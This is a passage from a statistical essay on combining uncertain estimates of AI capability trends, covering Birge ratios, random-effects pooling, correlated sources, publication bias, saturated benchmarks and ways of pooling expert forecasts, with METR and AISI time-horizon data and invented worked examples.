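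Much of that shortfall probably comes from using 1.96 as the multiplier. If the errors are off by a common factor, intervals of 1.96 scaled standard errors should contain the true value 81%, 88% and 92% of the time with 3, 5 and 10 studies, an average of 87%. Hong and Reed found almost exactly this average in their simulations without real differences between studies. The t multiplier would raise coverage in those simulations to 95%. Real differences lowered coverage by only about two more points. So with a handful of AI sources, using the t multiplier may matter more than choosing between the two models.

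### Multiplying errors and adding a variance

| Method | Mean | 95% interval | Weight of B | Weight of E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse-variance weighting | 4.50 | 4.1 to 4.9 | 46% | 4% |
| Birge ratio | 4.50 | 3.3 to 5.7 | 46% | 4% |
| Birge ratio with t multiplier | 4.50 | 2.8 to 6.1 | 46% | 4% |
| Random effects | 5.02 | 3.8 to 6.3 | 23% | 15% |
| Random effects, Hartung-Knapp | 5.02 | 2.8 to 7.3 | 23% | 15% |
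| Equal weights with t multiplier | 5.20 | 2.8 to 7.6 | 20% | 20% |

Scaling by the Birge ratio raises source B's error from 0.3 months to 0.88 and source E's from 1.0 to 2.92. E's error is still 3.3 times B's, so B keeps eleven times E's weight. Random-effects pooling instead adds the same variance, 1.77, to both sources, which raises B's total error to 1.36 months and E's to 1.66. B then has only one and a half times E's weight. The mean rises because most of the weight B loses goes to sources with longer doubling times.

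Equal weighting does not use the stated errors. The mean is 26 / 5 = 5.2 months. The standard deviation of the estimates is 1.92 months, so the standard error is 1.92 / √5 = 0.86 months. The interval is the mean plus or minus 2.78 standard errors, or 2.8 to 7.6 months. Random effects with the Hartung-Knapp correction gives nearly the same result, since it already weights these sources almost equally.

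Whether to multiply or add should depend on why the sources disagree. *An improved statistical treatment for radioassay-based background projection incorporating part-to-part variation* (2026) discusses physicists who measured the radioactivity of supposedly identical parts and got results that differed by more than the measurement errors. Some used the Birge ratio, which was meant to allow for unknown errors in measurements of one quantity, but the parts may have actually differed in radioactivity.

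Programming, driving and computer use can have different true doubling times. The Birge ratio would be better suited to results from several teams that measured the same model's success rate on the same tasks, with the same tools and token limit. Even a correctly scaled interval describes only the value shared by the measurements, so it cannot replace a prediction interval for a new domain.

### How often stated errors are too small

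*Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (Henrion and Fischhoff, 1986) compared successive measurements of constants such as the speed of light and counted how often a new result fell more than 2.3 reported standard deviations from the old one. A normal distribution would put 2% of results that far away. *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise* (Hammitt and Shlyakhter, 1999) gives the actual share as about 10% to 40%.

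The 2% benchmark is slightly too low because it leaves out the new measurement's error. If the new result is about twice as precise as the old one, chance alone would produce a gap that large about 4% of the time, which is still well below the observed range.

In *Not Normal*, Bailey (2016) avoided this problem by dividing the difference between two measurements by their combined error, √(sᵢ² + sⱼ²). He collected about 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities, each measured at least five times, and compared every pair of results for the same quantity.

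| Field | Pairs more than 2 errors apart | Pairs more than 5 errors apart | Range containing 95% of differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected from normal errors | 4.6% | 0.00006% | ± 1.96 errors |
| Medicine | 18% | 2.0% | ± 3.5 |
| Particle physics | 16% | 2.4% | ± 3.7 |
| Nuclear physics | 16% | 3.3% | ± 4.0 |
| Seven fundamental constants | 22% | 7.8% | ± 7.2 |
| Comparisons between laboratories | 35% | 12% | ± 9.0 |

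Some of the medical disagreement must reflect real differences between patients and treatments. Real differences cannot explain the disagreement over the fundamental constants, and they are unlikely to explain it in the laboratory comparisons, where each laboratory measured the same object or a share of the same sample. Old, crude methods do not explain the disagreement either, since most of the laboratory comparisons were recent, and leaving out results from before 2000 did not make large disagreements rarer in most fields.

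Bailey also found that researchers judge the typical size of their errors fairly well. The problem is a minority of results that are wrong by many times the stated error. Germany's national metrology institute published a value for the strength of gravity that was 50 standard errors from the accepted one, and took eight years to trace the mistake to an assumption about one component. In a test of radioactivity in water, one laboratory reported 139,352 ± 0.82 units when the true value was about 31.

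This pattern is evidence against the Birge ratio's central assumption, that every stated error is too small by the same factor. If that were true, disagreements would be larger but still normally distributed. When one source is badly wrong and the others are sound, the ratio widens the interval but does not reduce the bad source's weight. Equal weighting would not have fixed an average that included 139,352 either.

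Bailey recommends methods that tolerate outliers, such as the median. The median in the example is 5 months, and it would still be 5 months if source E reported 80 months instead of 8. If the sources are independent draws from some population, the range from the lowest to the highest estimate contains the population's median with 94% probability, because it misses the median only when all five estimates fall on the same side of it. The range here is 3 to 8 months, close to the interval from equal weighting.

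Forecasts have an even worse record than measurements. Hammitt and Shlyakhter describe nearly 400 projections of 1990 energy demand. The curve that best fits the errors puts almost half of outcomes more than two stated standard deviations from the projected value, compared with about a quarter for physical measurements. The projections gave ranges without probabilities, so the estimate of almost half assumes that the ranges were meant to contain 68% of outcomes. Projections from 1987 were generally closer than those from 1983, but their ranges were also narrower, so the errors were just as large relative to the ranges. Extrapolated AI trends resemble these projections more than they resemble laboratory measurements.

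### Whether precise sources deserve more weight

If the stated errors are right, ignoring them wastes information. In the example, with no real differences between the sources, the equal-weight average would have a standard error of 0.27 months instead of 0.20, the same loss of precision as discarding 44% of the data.

Inverse-variance weighting also protects against biased small studies. A small study needs a large estimated effect to reach statistical significance, so if journals prefer significant results, the small studies they publish tend to overestimate effects. In *Neither fixed nor random* (2015), Stanley and Doucouliagos use this argument against random-effects weighting, which gives small studies more influence. AI evidence would have the same problem if developers published small tests mainly when the results were impressive.

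A small stated error may come from a large sample or from leaving out some sources of error, as the unclustered standard error on the reading test DROP does. Bailey's data on nuclear lifetimes suggest that the most precise claims can also be the most overconfident. Relative to their stated errors, measurements with stated errors below 0.5% disagreed 1.8 times as much as less precise ones.

The example shows what is at stake in each case. Suppose one source has an unnoticed bias of 2 months:

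| Biased source | Effect with inverse-variance weights | With random-effects weights | With equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, the most precise | 0.92 months | 0.45 months | 0.40 months |
| E, the least precise | 0.08 months | 0.30 months | 0.40 months |

An analyst who worries mainly about exaggerated results from small studies should therefore stay near inverse-variance weights, and one who worries about large studies with understated errors should move towards equal weights. If the errors are random and the other four sources' stated errors are accurate, equal weights give the more accurate average only when B's real error is more than 1.75 times its stated one. The nuclear lifetimes suggest this is possible, but it is a large assumption to make without evidence.

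Capping any one source's weight is a precaution that loses less precision. If B gets at most 30%, and the others share the rest in their original proportions, the mean is 4.65 months. The standard error implied by the stated errors rises by only 5%, to 0.214. The cap makes the average more accurate if B's true error is more than 18% larger than its stated error. Scaling all the errors by the Birge ratio as well gives an interval of 3.4 to 5.9 months. The 30% limit is arbitrary, so an analyst should choose it before seeing which source it affects.

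Isaac's *Escape from Zanzibar* notes that in physics, random error sets a lower limit on a measurement's total uncertainty. Similarly, a small AI test is always imprecise, but making it larger doesn't guarantee accuracy. It is therefore reasonable to give noisy sources little weight while capping the weight of the most precise one.

For AI evaluations, a minimum error does this more directly than a percentage. An analyst who thinks the choice of harness alone can move a score by 5 points can add that uncertainty to every score from a single harness, however many questions the test has.

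### Sources that agree and are all wrong

The Birge ratio, random effects and equal weighting all use disagreement to detect hidden error, so they miss any error that the sources share. Isaac's main example is the speed of light. Four measurements made between 1935 and 1941 gave values between 299,771 and 299,776 km/s, with stated errors of 6 to 15 km/s, but the accepted value is now about 299,792.5 km/s.

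Inverse-variance weighting of those four results gives 299,773 ± 4.6, four standard errors too low. Their Birge ratio is 0.21, so the Particle Data Group's rule would leave the error unchanged. Random-effects pooling would estimate no between-source variance and give the same answer. Unrestricted weighted least squares would shrink the error to 0.9, leaving the true value 20 standard errors away. Equal weights would give an interval of about 299,769 to 299,777.

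Birge himself had recommended 299,776 ± 4. He later counted eight results from the period, by six investigators using four methods, which agreed twice as well as their stated errors implied. He attributed this to experimenters looking for mistakes in a strange result until it comes close to the accepted value, and then stopping. An AI evaluator who rechecks a doubling time only when it differs from METR's would create the same kind of agreement.

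During the Second World War, British engineers using radar to guide aircraft found that the official speed of light gave systematic discrepancies. Four new measurements from 1947 to 1950 then gave values from 299,792 to 299,796 km/s, and the most precise had a stated error of 0.25 km/s. Weighting these and the four older results by inverse variance gives 299,792.7 km/s, while weighting them equally gives 299,783 km/s. Precision was therefore a good guide once a better method existed, and equal weighting would have kept half of the old error.

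Before those new results had accumulated, a formula that discounts outliers would have rejected the first correct measurement. The Particle Data Group acknowledges that no procedure handles both a single wrong result and a wrong majority well, and that wrong majorities are not rare. It cites the physicist Barry Taylor's conclusion that the choice of formula matters less than the choice of data. This makes evidence from outside the usual AI benchmarks, such as the length of the tasks that AI completes inside companies, especially valuable.

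## Sources that share data, methods or blind spots

When an analyst averages several sources, independent errors partly cancel, but shared errors remain. The five hypothetical doubling times of 3, 4, 5, 6 and 8 months could all come from tasks that researchers timed in the same flawed way, and averaging them would not remove the resulting error.

### The effective number of sources

Suppose n sources have the same standard error s, and any two of their errors have a correlation of ρ, which is 0 for unrelated errors and 1 for identical ones. The variance of the sum of the errors consists of n variances of s² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρs². Dividing by n² gives

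variance of the mean = (s² / n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Independent sources would give s² / n. The extra factor is the same one that applies to related questions in a benchmark. Correlated sources therefore carry only as much information as a smaller number of independent ones:

effective number of sources = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If each source's error has variance s² and every pair of errors has correlation ρ > 0, averaging any number of sources reduces the variance no more than averaging 1/ρ independent sources would. Each error behaves like the sum of a part common to all the sources, with variance ρs², and a separate part, with variance (1 − ρ)s². Averaging shrinks only the separate parts. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, derived limits of this kind for normally distributed errors and found that they "tend to be remarkably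 low".

| Correlation | Five sources count as | A hundred count as | Upper limit | 95% interval in the invented example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 100 | None | 4.1 to 4.9 months |
| 0.2 | 2.78 | 4.81 | 5 | 4.0 to 5.0 months |
| 0.5 | 1.67 | 1.98 | 2 | 3.8 to 5.2 months |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 3.7 to 5.3 months |

The last column keeps the inverse-variance weights and the pooled mean of 4.50 months, but adds the covariances to the variance. It does not account for disagreement among the five sources. Random-effects pooling does, and with that method a correlation of 0.5 between the stated errors raises the standard error of the mean only from 0.65 to about 0.73 months. Shared errors matter most when the sources agree closely, because then nothing else widens the interval.

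Adding a correlated source can make an average less accurate. Source B has a standard error of 0.3 months and source E has one of 1.0, so inverse-variance weighting gives E 8% of the weight in an average of the two. That average is slightly more accurate than B alone if their errors are independent, but less accurate if the correlation between the errors is above 0.16. Above 0.3, the best weight for E is negative, because E mostly magnifies the error it shares with B, and subtracting a little of E removes some of that error. Choosing a negative weight depends on the analyst's guess at the correlation, so leaving E out is usually safer.

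*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar result for people who take advice from AI. In its model, a person treats the AI's recommendation as independent of what they already know, so they double-count the evidence they share with the AI. If the overlap is large enough and the AI is weak, the person makes worse decisions with the advice than without it, even though the advice contains some new information.

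### How AI sources come to share errors

METR's two task sets give a rough idea of how large ρ can be. If two averages of n₁ and n₂ independent, equally variable items share m items, their correlation is m / √(n₁n₂). METR's older set has 170 tasks and the newer one has 228, with 155 in both, so the correlation is about 0.79. Two estimates with that correlation count as 1.12 independent sources. The overlap is smaller among the long tasks that matter most for recent models. METR raised the number of tasks of eight hours or longer from 14 to 31, which gives a correlation of 0.67 if all the old ones stayed. These figures are approximate because time horizons are not simple averages, but treating the 165-day and 131-day doubling times as independent would still substantially understate the uncertainty.

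The reanalyses by Moss, ErnestScribbler, and Nguyen and Fithian also start from METR's results, so an unrepresentative set of tasks would affect all of them.

Many forecasts also depend on METR's results. Cotra started from METR's trend in her forecast for 2026, and Greenblatt used METR's doubling times to update his expectations about artificial general intelligence. *METR Time Horizons* uses METR's growth rate to derive a median of three years until such AI. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project considered METR's benchmark the best available for extrapolating to very capable AI. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* describes the chart as a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, a large review of the science of AI capabilities and risks. Agreement among these sources may therefore mostly reflect one dataset.

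But each forecaster adds a judgement about matters such as computing power, so the forecasts are not just copies. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated what partly repeated evidence is worth in a simple case. Two sources issue three reports each on a yes-or-no question, and any single report is right 65% of the time. When all three reports from one source agree, they are worth three independent reports if their errors are uncorrelated, 1.7 if the correlation is 0.3, 1.3 if it is 0.6, and 1 if the reports are copies.

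Shao and his colleagues then told four language models to count each source once. When the errors were unrelated, two of the stronger models followed the instruction almost perfectly, and their answers got worse. The instruction hurt one smaller model's answers when the errors were unrelated but improved them when the reports were copies. Merging every METR-based forecast into a single source would similarly throw away whatever the forecasters had added.

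The doubling times from METR and AISI have less in common. AISI used its own tasks and timed its own experts on a little over a third of them, relying on expert estimates for the rest. But both organisations test largely the same models and measure difficulty by human time. Because the tasks differ, the similarity between AISI's 4.7 months and the 4.2 months for METR's tasks is good evidence that neither set of tasks is very unusual. It is weaker evidence that the pace will last, because a few exceptional models would speed up both trends. Claude Mythos Preview sped up both. It was far above AISI's trend, and when AISI included it in the METR calculation, that doubling time fell to 4.0 months. If the errors in the two estimates have a correlation of 0.5, the estimates count as about 1.3 independent sources.

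Shared errors help in comparisons. If two results have the same standard error s and their errors have correlation ρ, the variance of their difference is 2s²(1 − ρ), so positive correlation makes the difference more certain but the average less certain. In his 2026 METR note on the limits of time horizons, Kwa makes this point about comparing models tested on the same tasks.

Experts come to share errors by reading the same reports. Transformer quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who described METR's benchmark as many people's introduction to the case that AI will matter greatly. If the errors of LEAP's 330 experts had a correlation of only 0.2, the panel would be as informative as fewer than five independent experts. Nobody can measure that correlation before the outcomes are known, but panel members do sometimes err in the same direction, as they did on time horizons in the panel Todd joined.

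### When sources agree too well

Cochran's Q compares sources only with one another, so an error common to all of them drops out. For k equally precise sources, the average value of Q is

(k − 1) × (1 − ρ + τ² / s²)

Random-effects pooling assumes that the sources' errors are uncorrelated (ρ = 0). If ρ is positive, the estimate of τ², the variance of the real differences between sources, is too low by ρs² on average, before the analyst replaces negative values with zero. For example, if each source has a standard error (s) of 0.5 months and ρ is 0.5, that estimate would average about zero even if τ were 0.35 months.

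In a separate invented example, five sources give estimates of 4.2, 4.4, 4.5, 4.6 and 4.8 months, each with a standard error of 0.5. Q is 0.8, so I² and the estimate of τ are both zero, and the pooled interval is 4.1 to 4.9 months. If the sources' errors had a correlation of 0.8, the correct interval for the mean would be 3.6 to 5.4 months, even if all five measured the same quantity. A Q of 0.8 or less occurs about 6% of the time when errors are independent and 59% of the time when their correlation is 0.8. Unusually close agreement is therefore a mild warning of shared errors, although five sources are too few to confirm this either way.

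An analyst who suspects a shared error should add its variance after pooling. Suppose all five sources in the main example could be wrong together by an amount with a standard deviation of 0.5 months, or a variance of 0.25. Adding 0.25 to the pooled variance gives a standard error of 0.54 months and an interval of 3.4 to 5.6 months. Adding 0.25 to each source's variance before pooling gives a standard error of only 0.32 months, because the formula then treats the shared error as five independent errors that partly cancel. Likewise, if every score comes from the same harness, the analyst should add the uncertainty about the harness once, after pooling.

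### Robust variance estimation

Hedges, Tipton and Johnson developed a method that does not require knowing ρ, in *Robust variance estimation in metaregression with dependent effect size estimates* (2010). The analyst puts estimates that may share errors into clusters, such as all the results from one laboratory, and measures how far each cluster as a whole strays from the mean. For a weighted mean, the formula is

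robust variance = (m / (m − 1)) × Σ (Σ wᵢeᵢ)² / (Σ wᵢ)²

where m is the number of clusters and eᵢ is the difference between estimate i and the mean. The inner sum in the numerator covers the estimates in one cluster, and the outer sum covers the clusters. If the estimates in a cluster err in the same direction, their deviations add up before the squaring and the variance grows. If they err independently, the deviations partly cancel.

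*Meta-regression with Dependent Effect Size Estimates* (Hedges, 2010) distinguishes errors that are correlated because the estimates use the same sample from true values that are correlated because the studies come from the same team. Its formula for the standard error works in both cases. The analyst still needs a rough guess at the correlation to choose efficient weights, and *Meta-analysis with Robust Variance Estimation* (Pustejovsky and Tipton, 2021) reports that common software assumes 0.8. A bad guess makes the estimated mean less precise but does not invalidate its standard error.

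The method needs many clusters, regardless of how many estimates each one contains. The 2010 paper's simulations suggest that 20 to 40 studies may be enough. Hedges reports nearly correct coverage with ten studies, each containing two to five equally correlated estimates. *Small sample adjustments for robust variance estimation with meta-regression* (2015) addresses the errors that arise with fewer studies.

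Suppose sources A, B and C in the invented example share one dataset, and D and E share another. The robust standard error of the pooled mean is then 0.79 months, almost four times the original. With two clusters, the t distribution has one degree of freedom and a multiplier of 12.7, which gives an interval of 4.5 ± 10 months. This interval is useless because two clusters give almost no evidence of how much clusters vary.

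Research on AI doubling times has the same problem, since only a handful of organisations measure them. Dozens of benchmarks with several results each would suit the method better, but Pustejovsky and Tipton assume that errors in different clusters are uncorrelated. Errors could still be correlated because different clusters would share models if results were grouped by benchmark, or benchmarks if they were grouped by model. For most AI questions, recalculating the interval with several values of ρ is more honest than estimating a single value.

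### Missing benchmarks and missing models

Selection can bias every source in the same direction. METR considers it plausible that people build benchmarks in fields where they expect progress within months, which would make AI seem to improve faster than it does in general. In its comparison of domains, METR also left benchmarks out of the main analysis if task length barely predicted success, as with questions about videos, because a time horizon means little there. The growth rates in that analysis therefore come from fields where the method works.

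METR does not know whether the gap between AI performance on benchmarks and on real work is a constant factor or a difference in growth rate. If real-world horizons are always a tenth as long as benchmark horizons, they reach any threshold 3.3 doublings later, or about 13 months later at four months per doubling. If they also grow at half the rate, the delay lengthens with every doubling, and multiplying benchmark horizons by a constant will not correct the forecast.

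The November update by Kinniment and colleagues partly filled the gap with tasks that computers cannot easily score. Newsroom America reports that models did worse than humans on one of them, scoring philosophical arguments. One would expect weaker results on such tasks if easily scored benchmarks overstate AI's abilities. But results from a single point in time do not show how fast models are catching up.

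Developers can also influence a test's results by training on similar material. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR's data had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range where leading models scored in 2025, and that the tasks' topics were public. A company could have raised its models' measured horizons by training them on those topics, perhaps without intending to.

Unreleased models cause a bias in the other direction, because the public record lags behind what companies have. A model can also improve without changing its name. AISI received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which became the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated network attacks. A constant lag lowers the apparent level of ability at any date but leaves the growth rate unchanged. If the lag grows by three months over two years, public models make only 21 months of progress in 24 months,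 and the measured doubling time is 14% too long.

### The best of many noisy scores

The highest of several noisy scores is usually too high. Suppose ten equally good models take tests with independent errors and a standard error of 4.6 points, as for a score of 70 out of 100 questions. The best of the ten scores will be about 7 points above the true success rate on average. If all ten models answer the same questions and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the excess falls to 5 points, because the shared part of the error moves every score equally and doesn't affect which one is highest. A developer who tries several harnesses and publishes the best score creates the same bias.

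Capability trends are deliberately based on the highest-scoring models. METR's comparison of domains, for example, includes only models whose horizon exceeds every earlier one. An interval that extends a factor of two in each direction means a standard error of about half a doubling. If errors are independent, the longest of five measured horizons from equally capable models would be about 0.6 doublings too high on average, or about 1.5 times the true value.

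The effect on the trend is much smaller. If every record is too high by the same factor, the slope does not change. If the excess grew from 0.3 to 0.6 doublings over two years, because companies released more models or intervals widened, the extra 0.3 doublings on top of about six real ones would make growth look 5% too fast. Anyone who needs the level can retest the leading model on new tasks.

### Funnel plots, PET-PEESE and selection models

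Medical researchers have developed several ways to detect and correct for unpublished studies. One of them, the funnel plot, shows each study's estimate on the horizontal axis and its standard error on the vertical axis, with the most precise studies at the top. When publication doesn't depend on results, the points form a symmetrical funnel, because imprecise studies scatter widely to both sides. If journals reject small studies without significant results, one of the lower corners is empty.

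PET-PEESE, which Stanley and Doucouliagos developed, turns the plot into a regression. PET, the precision-effect test, fits

xᵢ = a + b × sᵢ

with weights of 1/sᵢ². The intercept a is the predicted result of a study with no sampling error. PEESE, the precision-effect estimate with standard error, uses sᵢ² in place of sᵢ. Analysts usually report PEESE if the PET intercept is significantly different from zero, and PET otherwise.

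In the invented example, PET gives a doubling time of 2.4 months and PEESE gives 3.6, compared with the pooled mean of 4.5. The 95% interval for PET runs from −2.6 to 7.3 months, which includes zero, so the rule would choose PET. This makes little sense, because a doubling time of zero would mean infinitely fast growth, whereas an effect of zero is a natural hypothesis for a drug. The direction of the correction is also suspicious. If researchers preferred to publish dramatic progress, the imprecise sources should have short doubling times, yet the least precise source, E, has the longest. Perhaps E tested a slower domain with fewer tasks, in which case there is nothing to correct.

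AI evaluations violate the assumptions of these methods in other ways. The standard error of a score depends on the score itself. On a test with 100 questions, it is 5 points at a score of 50% and 3 points at 90%, so high scores look more precise and the funnel plot is asymmetric even if no results were withheld. Plotting scores against the number of questions avoids this. Time horizons skew the plot in the opposite direction. Longer horizons have wider intervals because suites contain few long tasks and, as Cotra notes, researchers more often have to guess how long those tasks take humans. A PET correction would treat the best models' wide intervals as a sign of publication bias and lower the average horizon.

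Significance also has little to do with which AI results appear. Companies publish scores when they release a model or beat a competitor. Selection models can represent such a rule, because they describe the filter explicitly. If a result of x has a probability g(x) of publication, published results have the density

f(x)g(x) / ∫ f(x)g(x) dx

where f is the density of all results, published or not. The analyst fits f and g together. In medicine, g usually depends on the p-value, but for AI it could depend on whether the score beats the previous record. Suppose a model's true success rate is 70%, the standard error is 4.6 points, and its developer publishes only scores above 70%. The average published score is then 73.7%.

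An analyst can learn very little about g from a handful of published results. They can try several versions of g and report how much the answer changes, but they cannot learn from the data which version is right. All three methods are better suited to large collections of similar experiments, such as studies of whether AI makes workers more productive, where researchers test for an effect and may leave a null result unpublished.

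For evaluations, it is more useful to know what the evaluator left out and why. For example, when METR moved to its new task set, it did not rerun some models because they had been far from the frontier at release. That omission is harmless when tracking the trend in the best models. It is harmful for a company to withhold a disappointing score, and an evaluator can prevent this only by agreeing beforehand to publish every result.

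### Saturated tests

A test is saturated when the best models solve nearly everything in it, as Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did with AISI's six cybersecurity tasks of eight hours or more. Such results are censored, meaning that the true value lies somewhere beyond what the test can measure. Scores of zero are also censored, at the test's lower limit.

Recording a test's upper limit as a model's actual result can make progress appear to slow when it hasn't. In another invented example, suppose five models come out four months apart with true horizons of 3, 6, 12, 24 and 48 hours, a doubling time of four months. If the longest task takes 12 hours and the evaluator records the last two models at 12 hours as well, the fitted doubling time is eight months. Leaving out saturated results does less harm in this example, but it discards the strongest models and can hide an acceleration.

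The standard solution is to fit a model that uses each result for what it shows. An exact result x contributes its probability density f(x) to the likelihood. A result at a ceiling c contributes the probability of any value above it:

1 − F(c)

where F(c) is the probability of a value up to c. In the example, the first three models imply a doubling time of four months, and the last two are compatible with that or with faster growth, but count against a slowdown.

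Even the lower bound is weaker than a perfect record suggests. If a model solves all of n independent tasks, the lowest success rate compatible with that result at 95% confidence is 0.05^(1/n), which is 61% for AISI's six long tasks. The six successes support a 50% horizon of more than eight hours on similar tasks, but they do not by themselves establish an 80% horizon of that length. That would take 14 such tasks without a failure, and repeating the same six would hardly help.

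When a model's estimated time horizon is longer than the longest tasks in the test, the exact figure comes mostly from the assumed curve. If a model succeeds at 90% of eight-hour tasks, METR's logistic formula gives a 50% horizon of 72 hours with a slope of 1 and 311 hours with a slope of 0.6. The slope also becomes hard to estimate as scores approach the ceiling. On a set of difficult science questions, METR found that once models had nearly saturated the test, the time humans needed for a question no longer predicted whether a model would get it right.

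METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) shows the problem in real data. Across a range of reasonable curves, Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80% horizon by a factor of two. The horizons of most other models were further from the suite's longest tasks and varied less. Capping every task at eight hours lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by 10% to 15%, but some remained above eight hours even though no task in the capped data was longer than that.

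A ceiling result should not enter a weighted average, because any realistic error bar for it would depend on assumptions about tasks nobody has run. An analyst without a statistical model for censored data can list the result separately as "more than eight hours" and look for a harder test. AISI's simulated network attacks may still distinguish models that its shorter tasks cannot. Mythos Preview completed one of these attacks in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three of ten, although a difference that size could be chance.

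Limits on test length can also produce false agreement between evaluators. AISI's tasks stop at 12 hours, and METR did not trust its old suite's measurements above 16 hours. If each organisation recorded every model that exceeded its limit as being at that limit, their results would be close together, the estimated between-source variance would be near zero, and both time-horizon estimates would be too low.

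## Pooling expert forecasts

Experts who forecast a date often give a probability distribution, such as a 10% chance by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2045. Different methods of combining these distributions can give very different amounts of uncertainty from the same forecasts.

### Five pooling rules

In an invented example, one expert expects an event in 2030 and another expects it in 2040. Each forecast is a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 years.

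The analyst can multiply the two probability densities year by year and rescale the product so that the total probability is one:

f(x) ∝ f₁(x) × f₂(x)

For normal distributions this is inverse-variance weighting. The inverse variances add up to 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2, so the combined variance is 2. The result is a bell curve centered on 2035 with a standard deviation of about 1.4 years.

The linear pool is the average of the experts' distributions, with weights that add up to one:

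f(x) = w₁f₁(x) + w₂f₂(x)

With equal weights, its mean is also 2035, but its standard deviation is 5.4 years. The curve peaks at 2030 and 2040, and at 2035 it is less than a tenth as high as at either peak.

The logarithmic pool multiplies the densities after raising each to the power of its weight:

f(x) ∝ f₁(x)^w₁ × f₂(x)^w₂

With equal weights, the logarithmic pool is a single bell curve centered on 2035 with a standard deviation of 2 years. For a yes-or-no event, the pooled odds are the geometric mean of the experts' odds.

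Averaging quantiles means averaging years instead of probabilities. The experts' forecasts reach a 10% probability in 2027.4 and 2037.4, so the pooled forecast reaches it in 2032.4. Repeating this for every probability again gives a bell curve around 2035 with a standard deviation of 2 years.

| Rule | Standard deviation | 95% interval | Probability of 2033 to 2037 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying densities | 1.4 years | 2032.2 to 2037.8 | 84% |
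| Logarithmic pool | 2.0 years | 2031.1 to 2038.9 | 68% |
| Averaging quantiles | 2.0 years | 2031.1 to 2038.9 | 68% |
| Linear pool | 5.4 years | 2026.7 to 2043.3 | 7% |

The median rule takes the middle expert's probability for each year. It is a separate rule only with three or more experts. With two, averaging their probabilities gives the linear pool, and averaging their years gives the quantile average. If a third expert expects the event in 2032, also with a standard deviation of 2 years, the median is that expert's forecast. The median would stay the same if the expert who said 2040 had said 2100.

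The logarithmic pool and the quantile average give the same result here only because the experts are equally confident. If the standard deviation were 1 year for the 2030 forecast and 4 years for the 2040 forecast, averaging quantiles would give 2035 with a standard deviation of 2.5 years. The logarithmic pool would give 2030.6 with a standard deviation of 1.4 years, because the more confident expert would have sixteen times as much influence. Like inverse-variance weighting, the logarithmic pool therefore gives too much influence to an overconfident expert.

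### What the rules assume about the experts

Multiplying densities is correct if each expert has separate evidence and has judged its strength correctly. The difference between two such experts' estimates would have a standard deviation of 2.8 years, so a gap of ten years or more would occur only about once in 2,500 cases. Each expert also assigns only a 13% probability to the multiplied forecast's 95% interval.

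The logarithmic pool and the quantile average treat two experts as no more informative than one, as if both had the same evidence. They also treat the difference between the experts' forecasts as error that cancels out, so the pooled forecast is as narrow as a single expert's, no matter how much the experts disagree.

The linear pool is right if one expert is correct and the analyst doesn't know which. It is the distribution the analyst would get by picking an expert at random and then drawing a year from that expert's forecast. It also preserves any probability the experts agree on. Both experts give 7% to the years 2033 to 2037, and so does the linear pool, while averaging quantiles gives 68%.

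The more sensible figure depends on why the experts disagree. If one thinks current methods will be enough and the other thinks AI will need a breakthrough that is a decade away, the years in between may be unlikely. If both are estimating the same growth rate, and one has guessed too high and the other too low, 2035 is a good guess.

### Uncertainty within experts and disagreement between them

The law of total variance splits the variance of the linear pool into the same two parts as for a forecast averaged over several growth curves:

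total variance = W + B

W is the average variance of the experts' individual forecasts, and B is the variance between their means. In the example, W is 4 and B is 25, so disagreement makes up 86% of the total variance of 29.

Murphy and colleagues used this method to split the variance in LEAP's forecasts. Panelists usually gave a median and the 25th and 75th percentiles, and the researchers fitted a distribution to each person's answers before averaging the distributions. They found that 49% of the variance was within experts and 51% was between them, so counting only the variance within experts would make the linear pool's standard deviation 30% too small.

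For one question, experts forecast the share of US work hours that generative AI would assist. The pooled forecast for 2025 had a standard deviation of 5.7 percentage points, with 65% of the variance coming from the experts' own uncertainty and the rest from disagreement between them. For 2030, the standard deviation was 22 points, and the share from the experts' own uncertainty fell to 53%. Disagreement therefore grew faster than the experts' own uncertainty for the later date. These shares depend on the shape of the fitted curves, since the experts did not say how far outside their middle 50% range the outcome might fall.

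The Forecasting Research Institute reports LEAP's forecast for artificial general intelligence as group medians, which leave out much of the disagreement between experts. The forecast's standard deviation of about 19 years mostly reflects a typical expert's own uncertainty. If half of the total variance is between experts, as it is on average in LEAP, the linear pool has a standard deviation of about 27 years.

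The share of forecast variance that comes from disagreement between experts varies a lot by question. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists and AI experts about the US economy under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. Disagreement between experts made up about 16% of the variance in forecasts of economic growth in 2030, but 52% for labour force participation in 2050. The researchers concluded that experts disagree about the long-run economy mainly because they expect different effects from highly capable AI, and less because they expect AI to advance at different speeds.

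### Why larger panels don't settle the question

If experts' forecasts are roughly normal with standard deviation σ, the median of a panel of n experts has a standard error of about

1.25 × σ / √n

For work hours in 2030, the median LEAP forecast was 18%, and the middle half of experts gave forecasts from 9% to 30%. This range corresponds to a σ of about 16 points. For panels of different sizes drawn from the same population, the formula gives:

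| Number of experts | 95% interval for the median | Middle half of experts |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18% ± 8.6 points | 9% to 30% |
| 80 | 18% ± 4.3 points | 9% to 30% |
| 320 | 18% ± 2.1 points | 9% to 30% |
| 10,000 | 18% ± 0.4 points | 9% to 30% |

The real forecasts are skewed, so these intervals are approximate. They describe how well the panel represents similar experts. Recruiting more people makes the median more certain, but it doesn't resolve the experts' disagreement or establish what will happen in 2030.

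The interval around experts' average forecast can be much narrower than the spread of their individual answers. When LEAP asked experts about the general pace of AI, their average answer for a "rapid" scenario by 2030 was 23%, with a 95% interval from 22.1% to 23.7%. The middle half of experts gave answers from 10% to 30%.

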